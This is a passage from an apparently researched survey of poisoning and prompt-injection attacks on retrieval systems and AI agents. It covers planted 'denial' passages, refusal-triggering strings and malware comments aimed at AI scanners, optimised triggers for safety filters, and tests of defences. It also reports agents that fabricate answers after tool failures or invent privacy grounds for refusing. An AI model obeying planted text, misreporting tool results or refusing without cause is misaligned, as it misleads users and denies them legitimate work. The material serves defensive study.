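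He suggests looking for evidence outside the model, such as agreement among passages or a second search. The two-vote rule discussed earlier should catch most of these cases, because only one passage supports the planted answer.

### Confidence under attack

If a model became less confident after reading a planted document, the system could refuse whenever confidence was low. Setiawan writes that misleading context makes a model sure of its answer, but his calibration figures do not establish this. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.74 with misleading passages and 0.69 with missing ones. When passages were missing, the models were almost always right to abstain but reported low confidence, so a large error can come from too little confidence as well as too much.

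Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, measured confidence more directly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions from 2Wiki, a dataset whose questions require several documents, with five retrieved documents each. In the poisoned version, two texts in the style of *PoisonedRAG* replaced two of the five. For a reply of T tokens, they averaged the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote:

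P_mean = (1/T) · Σₜ P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, X)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and X is the retrieved context. The researchers also drew ten replies to each question. The average probability was higher and the ten replies were more alike with planted texts than without them. Searching for hesitation or inconsistency would therefore miss these attacks, so the researchers based their detector on the model's attention to each document.

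They call the effect "blind confidence" and attribute it to planted texts that attackers optimise to make the desired answer likely. A simpler possible explanation is that the planted texts state an answer outright, while the genuine documents may require the model to combine several facts or may not contain the answer at all. A true document that stated the answer just as plainly might raise confidence by the same amount, but the experiment did not test this, and it used only one small model. Whatever the cause, a confidence threshold would not filter out these answers.

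Studies in which models report how sure they are mostly agree. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that models tended to give wrong answers with more confidence when the documents were misleading than when they were clean. *NOVA* (2026) placed false passages next to one that contained the right answer. Two 8-billion-parameter models stayed about as confident as they were with the right passage alone, even though their confidence had become a much worse guide to whether they were correct. Irrelevant passages raised their confidence.

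*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that, on questions targeted by an attack, a model answering questions about construction rules tended to rate its wrong answers higher than its correct ones. Of the 134 targeted answers that the model rated 5 while under attack, only 12% were strictly correct. Across the targeted questions, a correct answer was rated higher than a wrong one less than a fifth of the time, counting ties as half. A separate verifier did not solve the problem, because its confidence reflected how well the cited text supported the answer, and planted text can support a false answer very well.

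*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that choose an action without reasoning first. When the input contained planted text, calibration error exceeded 38% in six of eight combinations of model and attack. Raising the confidence threshold rejected more choices but did not reliably remove the wrong ones.

The refusal rule given earlier depends on the chance that an answer is right. A system that used the model's confidence to estimate that chance would often be most likely to answer when an attacker had supplied the answer.

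A confidence threshold gives attackers another way to force a refusal. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) lowered stated confidence by up to 30% with small changes to the question or the system's prompt, such as typing errors, synonyms or added trigger words. Many of the changes also altered the answer, and most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made matters worse. Outsiders who can only plant documents cannot make these changes, but the experiments show that stated confidence can shift for reasons unrelated to the evidence. An attacker might therefore be able to lower it as well as raise it.

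### When honest sources disagree

GRAB-RAG included no honest passage that contradicted the planted one, and its models were small. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested larger models that could find plenty of contradicting evidence. Its four generated worlds had a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites, with invented people, laws and organisations so that models could not answer from memory. Each model could search as often as it needed, read full articles and take up to 100 rounds. The prompt warned that some sources might be fabricated and advised cross-checking.

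The attack placed one false article at the top of the first search results. The true articles remained available below it and in later searches. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 587 questions, each asked ten times.

| Model | Without the false article | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |

The models hardly searched more when they found the false article. GPT-5 made an average of 6.6 tool calls with it and 6.5 without it, and the models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell. In one example, the models had to find the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles listed it as $2.5 million, but the false one listed it as $8.7 million. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six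 articles, including true ones, and still chose the false figure.

These results are evidence against the idea that honest sources will correct a planted one, but they do not directly measure suppressed abstention. The prompt asked for an answer without offering the option to abstain, and refusals count as errors in the published accuracy figures. At least some of the errors were refusals. In one case, o1 responded that the data were incomplete even though several articles contained the answer.

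People using the same search tool answered 98% of 50 questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. Shah and Ozgur use this result only to show that the questions were solvable. It is a weak basis for comparing people with the models, because the same annotator answered each question under both conditions. In about half of the cases, the annotator may already have found the answer in clean results before seeing the false article.

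The researchers suspect that models give too much weight to the top result, but they tested the false article only in that position. Rank probably matters more to an agent that chooses which articles to open than to a model that receives every document in its prompt. In *DenialRAG*, moving the planted passage to any of five positions made almost no difference to two small models that saw all five passages.

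### Explaining away the right answer

The false article about the invented law gave a wrong figure and also mentioned the correct one, $2.5 million, which it claimed came from an earlier draft. *DenialRAG*, published in August 2026, turns this approach into a systematic attack. Most earlier attacks avoided mentioning the right answer, presumably because doing so might remind the model of what it already knew.

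A DenialRAG passage has four parts. It states the wrong answer as fact, includes key terms from the question, names the right answer and gives a reason older sources reported it, and repeats the wrong answer, citing an official record. For a television season with 23 episodes, one planted passage gave the number as 24 and claimed that older summaries had counted a two-part finale as one episode.

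The landlord could write on his page that the fine in the city's register belonged to the building's previous owner and that the city had since corrected the entry. Without that explanation, a model that retrieved both the page and the register might notice the contradiction and abstain. With it, the model could resolve the contradiction in the landlord's favour.

The researchers compared this approach with other single-document attacks, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. The system had answered them all correctly before the attack. The table shows average success rates across the datasets, in per cent. The attack labelled "Update", from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes the right answer as outdated.

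| Model | False claim only | Injected instruction | Update | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67 | 49 | 77 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 87 | 72 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51 | 87 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 47 | 88 | 77 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 45 | 46 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54 | 94 | 84 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 55 | 79 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43 | 37 | 52 | 52 |

Denial worked best on small models. Its average success rate fell from 83.5% on the four cheaper models to 53% on the other four, the largest drop of any attack in the study. Newer versions did not always resist better, since GPT-5.2 was easier to mislead than GPT-4o.

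The researchers removed or changed one part of the passage at a time and tested each version on four models. Removing the denial lowered the attack's average success rate by 17 percentage points, while keeping the denial but not naming the right answer lowered it by about 9 points. A single sentence of denial without the longer explanation worked nearly as well as the full passage on two of the datasets. Adding more genuine passages offered little protection. With 20 passages in the prompt, the attack still succeeded on 93% of NQ questions with Mistral-7B and 83% with Llama-3.1-8B.

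These tests did not include GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, on which a denial worked no better than a plain false claim. *DenialRAG* suggests that a denial, by naming the right answer, gives stronger models a clear statement to check against what they know. That explanation would fit the GPT-5.5 result, but not the results for the other three models in the stronger group, where the denial still added 9 to 18 points.

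The success rates may also include replies that were not wrong answers. As in the *PoisonedRAG* tests, any reply containing the attacker's answer counted as a success, even if it reported both episode counts and declined to choose between them. The study did not report abstentions separately. It used only questions that the system could answer correctly beforehand, so it did not test what a denial does when no genuine evidence exists.

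The update method remained much more effective on GPT-5.5, with a success rate of 79%. The model's memory is less useful against this method because the claimed event may have happened after training. If the landlord wrote that the city cancelled his fine last month, a model could know that the fine was real and still have no reason to doubt the cancellation. The assistant would have to find a newer record from the city, or tell the tenant about the fine and say that only the landlord's page reports its cancellation.

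## 2024 to 2026: refusals forced through tool results

Most of the attacks described so far target a model that answers one question. An agent instead works through a task in many steps. It calls tools such as an email search, a web browser or a database, and adds each result to its prompt before choosing the next step. A tenant might ask an agent to read the listings for five flats, look up each landlord in the city's register and draft an application for the best flat. If the page returned for one landlord triggers a refusal, the whole task can end, including the work on the other four flats.

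### How one result can stop a long task

Suppose each tool result has a chance p of causing a refusal, independently of the others. The chance that a task needing n results ends in a refusal is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates programs that screen tool results for prompt injection. It counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's results. The system then either drops the flagged result or stops and asks a human, and the user loses the task even if the result was harmless. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless results, and its errors are independent, a harmless task with 18 results has about a 17% chance of being blocked.

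Retrying may not help, because the agent's prompt usually contains the results of earlier steps, including the text that caused the refusal. Text saved to an agent's memory can last longer. In the attack on self-updating defences described earlier, one planted incident changed the stored rules, which then blocked later legitimate requests.

Agents also often have only one source, such as an invoice or the result of a register query, so they cannot take a vote among sources. The attacker's text may be inside that one source. Reading sources separately cannot remove planted text from an email that also contains the information the agent needs.

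### Denial-of-service texts in AgentDojo

Denial-of-service attacks stop a system from working, and *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) counts ending an agent's task early as one. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of such attacks. The benchmark has 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking accounts, which are paired with attackers' goals to make 629 cases. A program checks the agent's reply and the state of the accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

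The researchers put five kinds of denial-of-service text in tool results. One told the agent to stop, one consisted of swear words, one asked it to solve a captcha, one told it to email someone an insulting message, and one claimed that the result contained illegal material and that felony charges could follow. None disrupted the agent more than an ordinary injection, which posed as an important message from the user and asked the agent to do another task first.

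They also compared that message with three simpler injections on GPT-4o. The figures are percentages of cases.

| Text in the tool result | Agent did what the attacker wanted | User's task failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 |
| A to-do note | 4 | 33 |
| An order to ignore previous instructions | 5 | 33 |
| The injection from an older benchmark | 6 | 31 |
| The "important message" | 58 | 50 |

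Injections that GPT-4o ignored hardly affected its work. The important message raised failures from 31% to 50%, so it stopped about 27% of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. None of the five denial-of-service texts caused more failures.

These figures combine refusals with other failures, such as completing the task but also obeying the attacker. Some failures were unavoidable, even for an agent that ignored the attacker. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some AgentDojo injections overwrite information the task requires, such as the contents of a bill the agent has to pay.

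The five texts were generic, which may explain why they did no better. TabooRAG invents a risk to suit each question, and its results suggest that a warning specific to the task would stop more agents.

### False alarms in safety filters

An attacker who only wants to stop an agent's work can also do so by triggering the filter that screens text before the agent reads it. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a later version of GPT-4o under attack completed 61% of AgentDojo tasks without a filter, but only 32% with an injection detector. The detector often correctly flagged tool results that contained injections, but the user still lost tasks that the agent could have completed.

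Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, made filters flag harmless text. Their main target was the safety classifier Llama Guard. They looked for a short string a that would turn the verdict on every safe request m to "unsafe", by minimising

L(a) = E(a) + w₁ · length(a)² + w₂ · sim(a, a₀)

E(a) is low when the filter is likely to label a request "unsafe" after the string a is added to it. The search starts from a harmful request, a₀, and the weights w₁ and w₂ reward strings that are short and no longer resemble a₀. At each step, a program uses the filter's gradients to replace some tokens, and deletes the ones that matter least. The result is a string of about 30 to 50 characters that looks like nonsense but still contains fragments that trigger the filter.

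The table shows the percentage of safe requests that each version of Llama Guard blocked, depending on where the string appeared.

| Filter | At the end | At the start | At a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96 | 68 | 54 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97 | 92 | 80 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99 | 94 | 84 |

Newer versions were easier to trigger. Even when the string could not contain any words from a list of toxic words, placing it at the end made Llama Guard 3 block 98% of requests.

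The attack was much weaker without access to the filter's internals. The researchers made GPT-4o refuse at most 16% of requests by trial and error, and only 0.7% with strings built on Llama Guard 3. They attribute this to GPT-4o's reasoning, but that explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o normally replies without a separate reasoning stage. The two defences they tried damaged the filter, which then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of safe ones.

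Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the prompt templates on the user's computer, for example through a software flaw, rather than write tool results. To set off a filter that reads web pages or emails, the strings would have to work when surrounded by much more text, and the attack was less successful on longer requests. The experiments therefore show that an open filter can be very easy to set off, but not how often a planted page would do it.

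A filter can also block work without reaching a verdict. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used text in fetched content to make a filter reason for so long that it delayed every agent sharing the filter.

### A test string that stopped Claude

Anthropic's own documentation included a test string that made its Claude models stop and report a refusal. Frichette explains on the security site Hacking the Cloud that a model can refuse halfway through a reply, and that the string let developers check how their programs handled this without writing a forbidden request.

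Anyone could put the same string in a document or a tool result. If an application resent the conversation with each request, it resent the string too, and Claude kept refusing until someone removed the string or reset the session. Frichette describes this as a risk in how applications combine trusted and untrusted text, not as a flaw in Claude. The behaviour has since been patched.

At least one agent seems to have been stopped this way outside a laboratory. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on an AI agent's blog, reports that someone placed the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and that the agent's session ended every time its scheduled program fetched the page. The attacker only needed to be able to edit that page. The post is the agent's own account, but the mechanism it describes matches the documented behaviour.

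Site owners have used the string too. A blogger known as Aphyr, tired of spam written by language models, added it to every page of a personal site. When someone asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat paused and showed a message that safety filters had flagged the conversation. If the landlord had added the string to his page, an agent comparing five flats might have stopped before finishing.

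### Malware that tries to make scanners refuse

The clearest evidence that criminals use such text comes from malware. Many companies use a language model to examine suspicious code, and the code's author can write comments for the model to read. The computer skips comments when it runs the program, so adding them doesn't change how the malware works.

The first examples were meant to make AI systems judge malware harmless. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a malicious script from January 2025 with a comment telling AI systems that the script only generated prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, at least four different actors copied the comment word for word into nine other scripts. Fetterman's company, Cisco Talos, has collected 84 samples from four families of malware that contain text addressed to AI analysts. The most effective techniques produced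 the result the attacker wanted in about 35% of test runs.

By June 2026, some malware was designed to trigger a refusal instead. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through JavaScript packages. The file opened with text about classified weapons documents, followed by the malicious code. Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the same file to several models. Safety filters blocked the analysis in every Claude set-up and in Gemini's programming interface, but not in Gemini's chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified the attack.

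Cohen saw the blocked models begin to describe the suspicious code before the filter replaced their replies with a refusal, so they had not mistaken the file for a safe one. A model that resists injected instructions can evidently still be blocked this way. When The Stack tested malware containing instructions to report it as clean, ChatGPT 4o and Perplexity's Sonar obeyed, while Claude did not.

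The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 also tried this against a target in Ukraine. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026, describes the group's script, which contained a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. The script installed a program for delivering more malware.

These attacks are real, but the evidence that the text works comes from researchers' tests, not from known cases of victims' scanners missing the malware. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) points out that conventional detection still works on such files. The text can also help defenders, since legitimate code has little reason to contain it.

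The harm from a forced refusal depends on how the receiving program handles it. If a scanner treats "no answer" as "nothing found", it gives false assurance that the file is safe. Cohen advises sending refused files to other tools or to a person. That prevents the false assurance but takes time, and Cisco Talos warned in August 2026 that refusals during an investigation may give an attacker time to finish.

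### When a tool returns nothing

Tool results can also lead an agent to answer when it should not, even if they contain no persuasive text. For example, if a city's register of landlord fines is offline and the lookup tool returns an empty list, the agent may tell a tenant that their landlord has never been fined.

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested this with 12 simulated business tools and 30 ordinary requests, such as looking up a customer's profile. Every tool reported success but returned an empty list, a null value, an error code in place of data, or a record with its contents missing. Four models from 2024 produced 396 usable replies. In 56.6% of them, the model treated the failure as a real result, and in 43.2% it reported a technical problem.

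The first figure somewhat overstates the error. A working database also returns an empty list when it has no matching record, so "no transactions found" can be a fair reading. Error codes don't support that reading, and the two GPT models made the mistake most often with those.

Almost none of the replies cited privacy or policy. When Singh added to the system prompt a sentence about protecting privacy and confidential information, refusals on those grounds rose from 1 in 396 to 15 in 380 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. No rule forbade any of the lookups, so the models had made up the reason. An operator who saw only the refusals would not learn that the tool was broken.

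### Wrong results that look normal

Agents notice errors that a tool reports much more often than wrong values that look normal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) inserted faults into the tools of six models in 1,920 trials. The agents recognised that something was wrong in 91.3% of trials when a tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the normal format. They also reported problems 26.8% of the time when there were none, so the wrong value raised the rate by just 32 percentage points. Asking the agents to check each result did not eliminate the difference between the two kinds of failure.

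Some tool results are true but incomplete. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, gives the example of an agent that receives the first 1,000 of 10,000 database records and presents them as the complete set.

Other studies measure how often agents assert things that their tools never returned. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident, invented answer. The agents usually accepted the bad data when they first saw it, before any retry. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a missing value, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. It also audited nine prompts from widely used agent software and found that none included instructions for handling a tool failure. Adding one sentence that named a failure state reduced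 dishonest replies about tenfold.

That sentence helps when the agent can tell that something is missing. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) compared several ways of handling a plausible wrong number and found that this kind of error is harder to catch.

| What the agent received | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|
| The wrong value alone | 74.0 |
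| The value with a warning | 70.1 |
| The value, a warning and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2 |
| No value, because the surrounding program withheld it | 1.7 |

A warning did little by itself, because the agents tended to give a number anyway. Permission to abstain did nothing without the warning. Combining the two worked well on average, but the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

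The faults in these studies imitate accidents, but they indicate what an attacker would choose. An attacker who controls a tool's reply and wants a wrong answer would return a false value that looks normal, since agents notice those least. An attacker who wants the agent to give up could fake an error message, since agents nearly always take those seriously. Withholding suspicious values prevents wrong answers by making the agent abstain, so an attacker could also force a refusal by making a correct value look suspicious.

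## 2024 to 2026: how defences performed in tests

A defence can act when a document enters the database, when the system searches, while the model reads the results, or after a user complains about a reply. Nearly all published tests use questions that the database can answer. They measure whether a defence prevents forced refusals or wrong answers, but seldom whether the system still abstains when the evidence is missing. Abstention matters too, because a defence that makes a model more willing to answer may also make it easier to mislead.

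### Unusual wording

The jamming search produces strings of tokens that nobody would write, and a program can detect them by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

The researchers who developed jamming used Llama-2-7b to measure the perplexity of about 680 of their blockers and 250 clean documents. A perplexity of 16 means that the model was about as unsure at each token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones. The blockers averaged 290.64 and the clean documents 15.93, and a randomly chosen blocker scored higher than a randomly chosen clean document about 95% of the time.

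A perplexity filter needs a threshold, and one set high to avoid rejecting genuine texts can miss most planted texts. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used the highest perplexity among 1,000 clean texts from the same database. On NQ, the filter missed practically every planted text from all nine attacks tested, including jamming. On HotpotQA, it missed 90% of the jamming texts but caught 80% of BadRAG's and all of Phantom's. The NQ sample probably contained at least one genuine text with unusually high perplexity, which raised the threshold above the planted texts. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also reject more genuine texts, and the system would then abstain on questions that only those texts answer.

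An attacker who expects this filter can add a readability score to the search, or have a language model write the text. When Li and colleagues scored retrieved passages with GPT-2, the jamming and MutedRAG documents stood out, but the scores of TabooRAG documents overlapped with those of clean documents.

### Filters for instructions and false claims

Prompt-Guard is a small classifier from Meta designed to detect injected instructions. Li and colleagues first used it to screen only newly uploaded documents. This cut jamming's average success rate across nine models and three datasets from 30% to 7%. It cut the false warning's success rate against GPT-5.2 on HotpotQA from 88% to zero. It had little effect on TabooRAG, which contains no instructions.

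They then tested six defences against TabooRAG with GPT-5.2, this time using Prompt-Guard on every retrieved passage just before the model read it. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Defence | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 68.5 | 94.5 |
| Rewording the question | 74.1 | 43.8 | 95.4 |
| Prompt-Guard on retrieved passages | 76.9 | 71.2 | 83.1 |
| Relevance check on retrieved passages | 71.3 | 66.7 | 78.5 |
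| Second model checks each refusal | 75.9 | 66.0 | 93.8 |
| Plausibility check on uploads | 75.0 | 64.7 | 92.3 |
| Fake-news classifier on uploads | 53.7 | 67.3 | 76.9 |

Prompt-Guard did slightly worse when it filtered retrieved passages than when it screened uploads, and on two datasets the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. Li and colleagues explain that a filter on retrieved passages can remove genuine evidence and leave the planted document in place. Screening only uploads avoids this because the existing documents stay in the database, but it doesn't catch text that an attacker planted earlier.

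In the relevance check, GPT-5.2 rated how well each passage fitted the question, and the system dropped any that scored below 0.5 out of 1. TabooRAG writes its documents to fit the question, so most of them passed.

The plausibility check used a small model to compare each document with two statements, one calling it a plausible web page and the other calling it fabricated. The researchers set the threshold so that about 95% of genuine passages would pass. On NQ, 96.3% of TabooRAG's documents passed, so the check flagged them no more often than genuine passages.

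The fake-news classifier used the same kind of threshold and helped on two datasets but failed on MS-MARCO. Li and colleagues suggest that the varied questions there led to documents that looked less like news. If so, the classifier was recognising a writing style rather than falsehood, and an attacker could choose another style. TabooRAG's program already tests every draft for rank and refusal, and could also test each one against a public classifier.

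These filters can reduce forced refusals, but the last two reject about one genuine passage in twenty by design. None would do much about suppressed abstention, because a document like the landlord's advertisement contains no instruction, fits the question and sounds plausible.

The check on refusals failed for a different reason. A second model read the question, the documents and the refusal, and rejected any refusal that the documents did not support. It accepted nearly all the refusals TabooRAG caused, because TabooRAG's document supplies a reason to refuse. The check might work better if the second model had to judge whether any passage answers the question. If the city's register were in the prompt, the answer would be yes, whatever was on the landlord's page. But this version would also favour answering when the only answer comes from a planted page, so it could reduce forced refusals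 but lead the system to answer when it should abstain.

### Rewording the question and retrieving more

Blockers from the jamming search depend on the exact wording of the question. When GPT-4 Turbo reworded each of 50 NQ questions five times, the jamming rate fell from 32–72% to 2–16%. In all but one setting, the retriever still fetched the blocker for at least 59% of the rewordings, so most of the protection came from how the answering model reacted to the changed prompt.

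Rewording a question can change whether the system answers, even without an attack. It turned an answer into a refusal in 5% to 14% of cases and a refusal into an answer in 6% to 10%. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo translated a question about the festival of Holi into Hindi, and Llama-2-7b explained Passover instead. An attacker can counter this defence by tuning the blocker document on several wordings at once, which multiplies the number of test questions by the number of wordings.

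Rewording the question helped against TabooRAG only on MS-MARCO. TabooRAG's documents make sense on their own and repeat the topic's main terms, so they still match a reworded question.

Paraphrasing the documents worked well against jamming. When GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased the blockers, fewer than 10% of questions stayed jammed, because the paraphrases removed most of the odd tokens. But an operator would have to rewrite every document in the database, which would be expensive and could introduce errors. A good paraphrase would also keep any invented danger that a document describes, which could still cause a refusal.

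Raising k, the number of documents retrieved, from 5 to 10 diluted the blocker and cut the jamming rate from 66% to 51% on Llama-2-7b and from 39% to 26% on Vicuna-7b. But when Li and colleagues tested TabooRAG on NQ with k from 1 to 10, the attack generally succeeded more often as k grew, because a longer list was more likely to include the planted document.

A larger k has a similar drawback for suppressed abstention. It makes the system more likely to find a genuine record if there is one, but if there isn't, it raises the chance that the landlord's page will be the only source with an answer.

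Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, but this is not a dependable defence either. One reranker cut TabooRAG's success rate on HotpotQA from 94.5% to 70.8%, even though the planted document still reached GPT-5.2 for 97% of questions. The reranker had probably found better genuine passages to accompany the planted one. Another reranker raised the attack's success rate on NQ from 76.3% to 89.8%.

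### Training models to ignore planted instructions

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to treat documents as data rather than instructions. Both put the operator's instructions and the documents in separate parts of the prompt. StruQ trains the model to give the right reply even when the documents contain a planted instruction. SecAlign's training also penalises the reply that obeys the planted instruction.

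The jamming researchers tested both on 20 NQ questions that the models answered when there was no attack. The table shows the percentage of attacks that caused a refusal citing missing information, first for blockers made by the search and then for injected instructions.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 60 / 45 | 80 / 60 | 15 / 5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35 / 55 | 40 / 15 | 5 / 5 |
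| Mistral-7B | 35 / 70 | 50 / 20 | 5 / 0 |

StruQ greatly reduced injection on two models but not on Llama-7B. It also made the search more successful in eight of the nine combinations of model and target refusal, raising the average success rate from 42% to 56%. With SecAlign, the average was 11%.

The researchers were not surprised, because StruQ is known to resist ready-made instructions better than text optimised against the model. That explains why StruQ failed to stop the search, but not why the search did better with StruQ than without it. StruQ's training examples contain instructions, so they taught the model little about the odd tokens in the blockers. The training may also have made the model quicker to abandon an answer when a document looked strange. Measuring how often random tokens caused refusals before and after training would test this. The size of the increase is uncertain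 because, with only 20 questions, each is worth five percentage points.

SecAlign can also make a model ignore legitimate instructions. If the model ignored the operator's instruction to say "I don't know" when evidence is missing, it could answer more often when it should abstain. The jamming tests did not measure this. An attacker can also avoid both defences by planting claims without instructions, as TabooRAG does. This kind of training is therefore better suited to stopping MutedRAG or the false warning in SafeRAG.

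### What RAG Security Bench found

The broadest comparison is RAG Security Bench, a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences introduced in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). The main tests used GPT-4o mini and five retrieved texts. The attacks were stronger than a single blocker document. Judging by the published retrieval scores, the attacker planted five texts per question, and in the refusal attacks on NQ, about four of the five retrieved texts were planted.

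Four of the defences change how the model uses the texts:

- RobustRAG has the model read them separately and combines the answers.
- InstructRAG has the model explain how the texts lead to its answer.
- AstuteRAG compares the texts with what the model remembers.
- TrustRAG removes texts that are suspiciously similar to one another, then compares the rest with the model's memory.

The table shows results on NQ for the three versions of jamming. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of refusals.

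| Defence | Injected instruction | Text by a language model | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 / 85 | 13 / 87 | 29 / 59 |
| Rewording the question | 11 / 88 | 2 / 97 | 37 / 55 |
| Perplexity filter | 15 / 85 | 12 / 88 | 26 / 63 |
| RobustRAG | 42 / 53 | 78 / 11 | 76 / 11 |
| InstructRAG | 79 / 7 | 78 / 0 | 81 / 0 |
| AstuteRAG | 78 / 8 | 73 / 1 | 82 / 0 |
| TrustRAG | 75 / 1 | 74 / 1 | 76 / 0 |

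With the last three defences, GPT-4o mini rarely refused, but it answered only 73% to 82% of these questions correctly, down from 99% before the attack. Between 14% and 26% of the replies were neither correct nor refusals. A few may have been refusals in unusual words, but most were presumably wrong answers. Without a defence, the first two attacks had produced almost no such replies.

The Phantom results help show where these errors came from. On NQ, the retriever almost never fetched Phantom's planted texts, so this test shows roughly how each defence affects ordinary questions. Accuracy was 99% without a defence, 98% with InstructRAG, 95% with AstuteRAG, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG. Most of TrustRAG's wrong answers therefore seem to be a side effect of the defence, while InstructRAG and AstuteRAG made most of theirs only under attack. The comparison is rough because the Phantom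 questions were different and contained trigger words. Rewording did worst on this test, with 30% refusals, although the planted texts caused none without it.

RobustRAG did much worse against injected instructions than against the other two attacks. This may be because it discards a plain "I don't know" but can keep keywords from refusals worded differently, if those keywords appear often enough.

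Like the conflict checks in GRAB-RAG, AstuteRAG and TrustRAG rely on the model's memory. They therefore probably did better on NQ's questions about Wikipedia facts than they would on questions about one landlord's fines.

A defence that prevented refusals did not necessarily prevent wrong answers. Texts in the style of *PoisonedRAG* produced the attacker's answer on 62% of NQ questions without a defence, 58% with AstuteRAG, 57% with InstructRAG, 31% with RobustRAG and 5% with TrustRAG. A model that looks harder for an answer may find the correct one if the planted texts only cause refusals, but it can find the attacker's answer if they supply one. An attacker who could no longer make a system protected by InstructRAG refuse could switch to planting false claims.

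Every question in the benchmark had an answer in the database, so the benchmark did not measure whether planted documents make a system answer when it should abstain. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG might well make this problem worse, since they did little to prevent false answers even when the correct answer was available.

Zhang and colleagues also found that adding correct texts works as a defence. They added five per NQ question, each starting with the question itself. Refusals caused by injected instructions fell from 85% to 3%, and those caused by the search fell from 59% to 1%. The new texts pushed most planted ones out of the top five. An operator can do this only for questions whose wording and answer it knows in advance, although a city could publish clear pages on the questions that tenants ask most. One version of the attack that calls the right answer outdated still succeeded on 50%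 of questions with five extra texts and on 20% with thirty.

The BadRAG and Phantom attacks mostly failed when the retriever compared vectors by cosine similarity, but did much better when it used the dot product. Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product grows with a vector's length, so an attacker with a copy of the retriever can raise a text's score by making its vector longer.

### Detecting attacks from the model's attention

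Ren and colleagues, who found that planted texts can raise a model's confidence, looked for a signal inside the model instead. A language model assigns attention weights, which determine how much each new token draws on each earlier one. For a document Dₖ with Lₖ tokens, their detector D-SCAN computes

Attn(Dₖ) = (1/Lₖ) · Σₜ Σⱼ αₜⱼ

where αₜⱼ is the weight that the new token t gives to token j in the document. Dividing each document's value by the total gives shares wₖ, and the entropy

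H = −Σₖ wₖ log wₖ

shows how evenly the model spread its attention. Five documents with equal shares give H = 1.61. If one document has 60% and the others 10% each, H falls to 1.23. The researchers found lower entropy under attack, with attention concentrated on the planted documents, and trained a simple classifier on this and related measures.

Tests of D-SCAN placed two *PoisonedRAG* texts among five documents, on three datasets whose questions require several documents. With ten replies per question, D-SCAN scored a randomly chosen attacked case as more suspicious than a clean one 83% to 93% of the time, depending on the dataset. With one reply, the range was 80% to 88%, only one to three percentage points better than asking Qwen2.5-7B directly whether the context was poisoned. D-SCAN also detected attacks that had not changed the answer.

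Half of the test cases were attacks, which makes detection look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 20% of clean questions. If attackers target one question in a hundred, only about 4% of its alarms are real. A system that refused after every alarm would prevent some answers based on planted text, including answers to questions it should have refused, but it would cause far more false abstentions.

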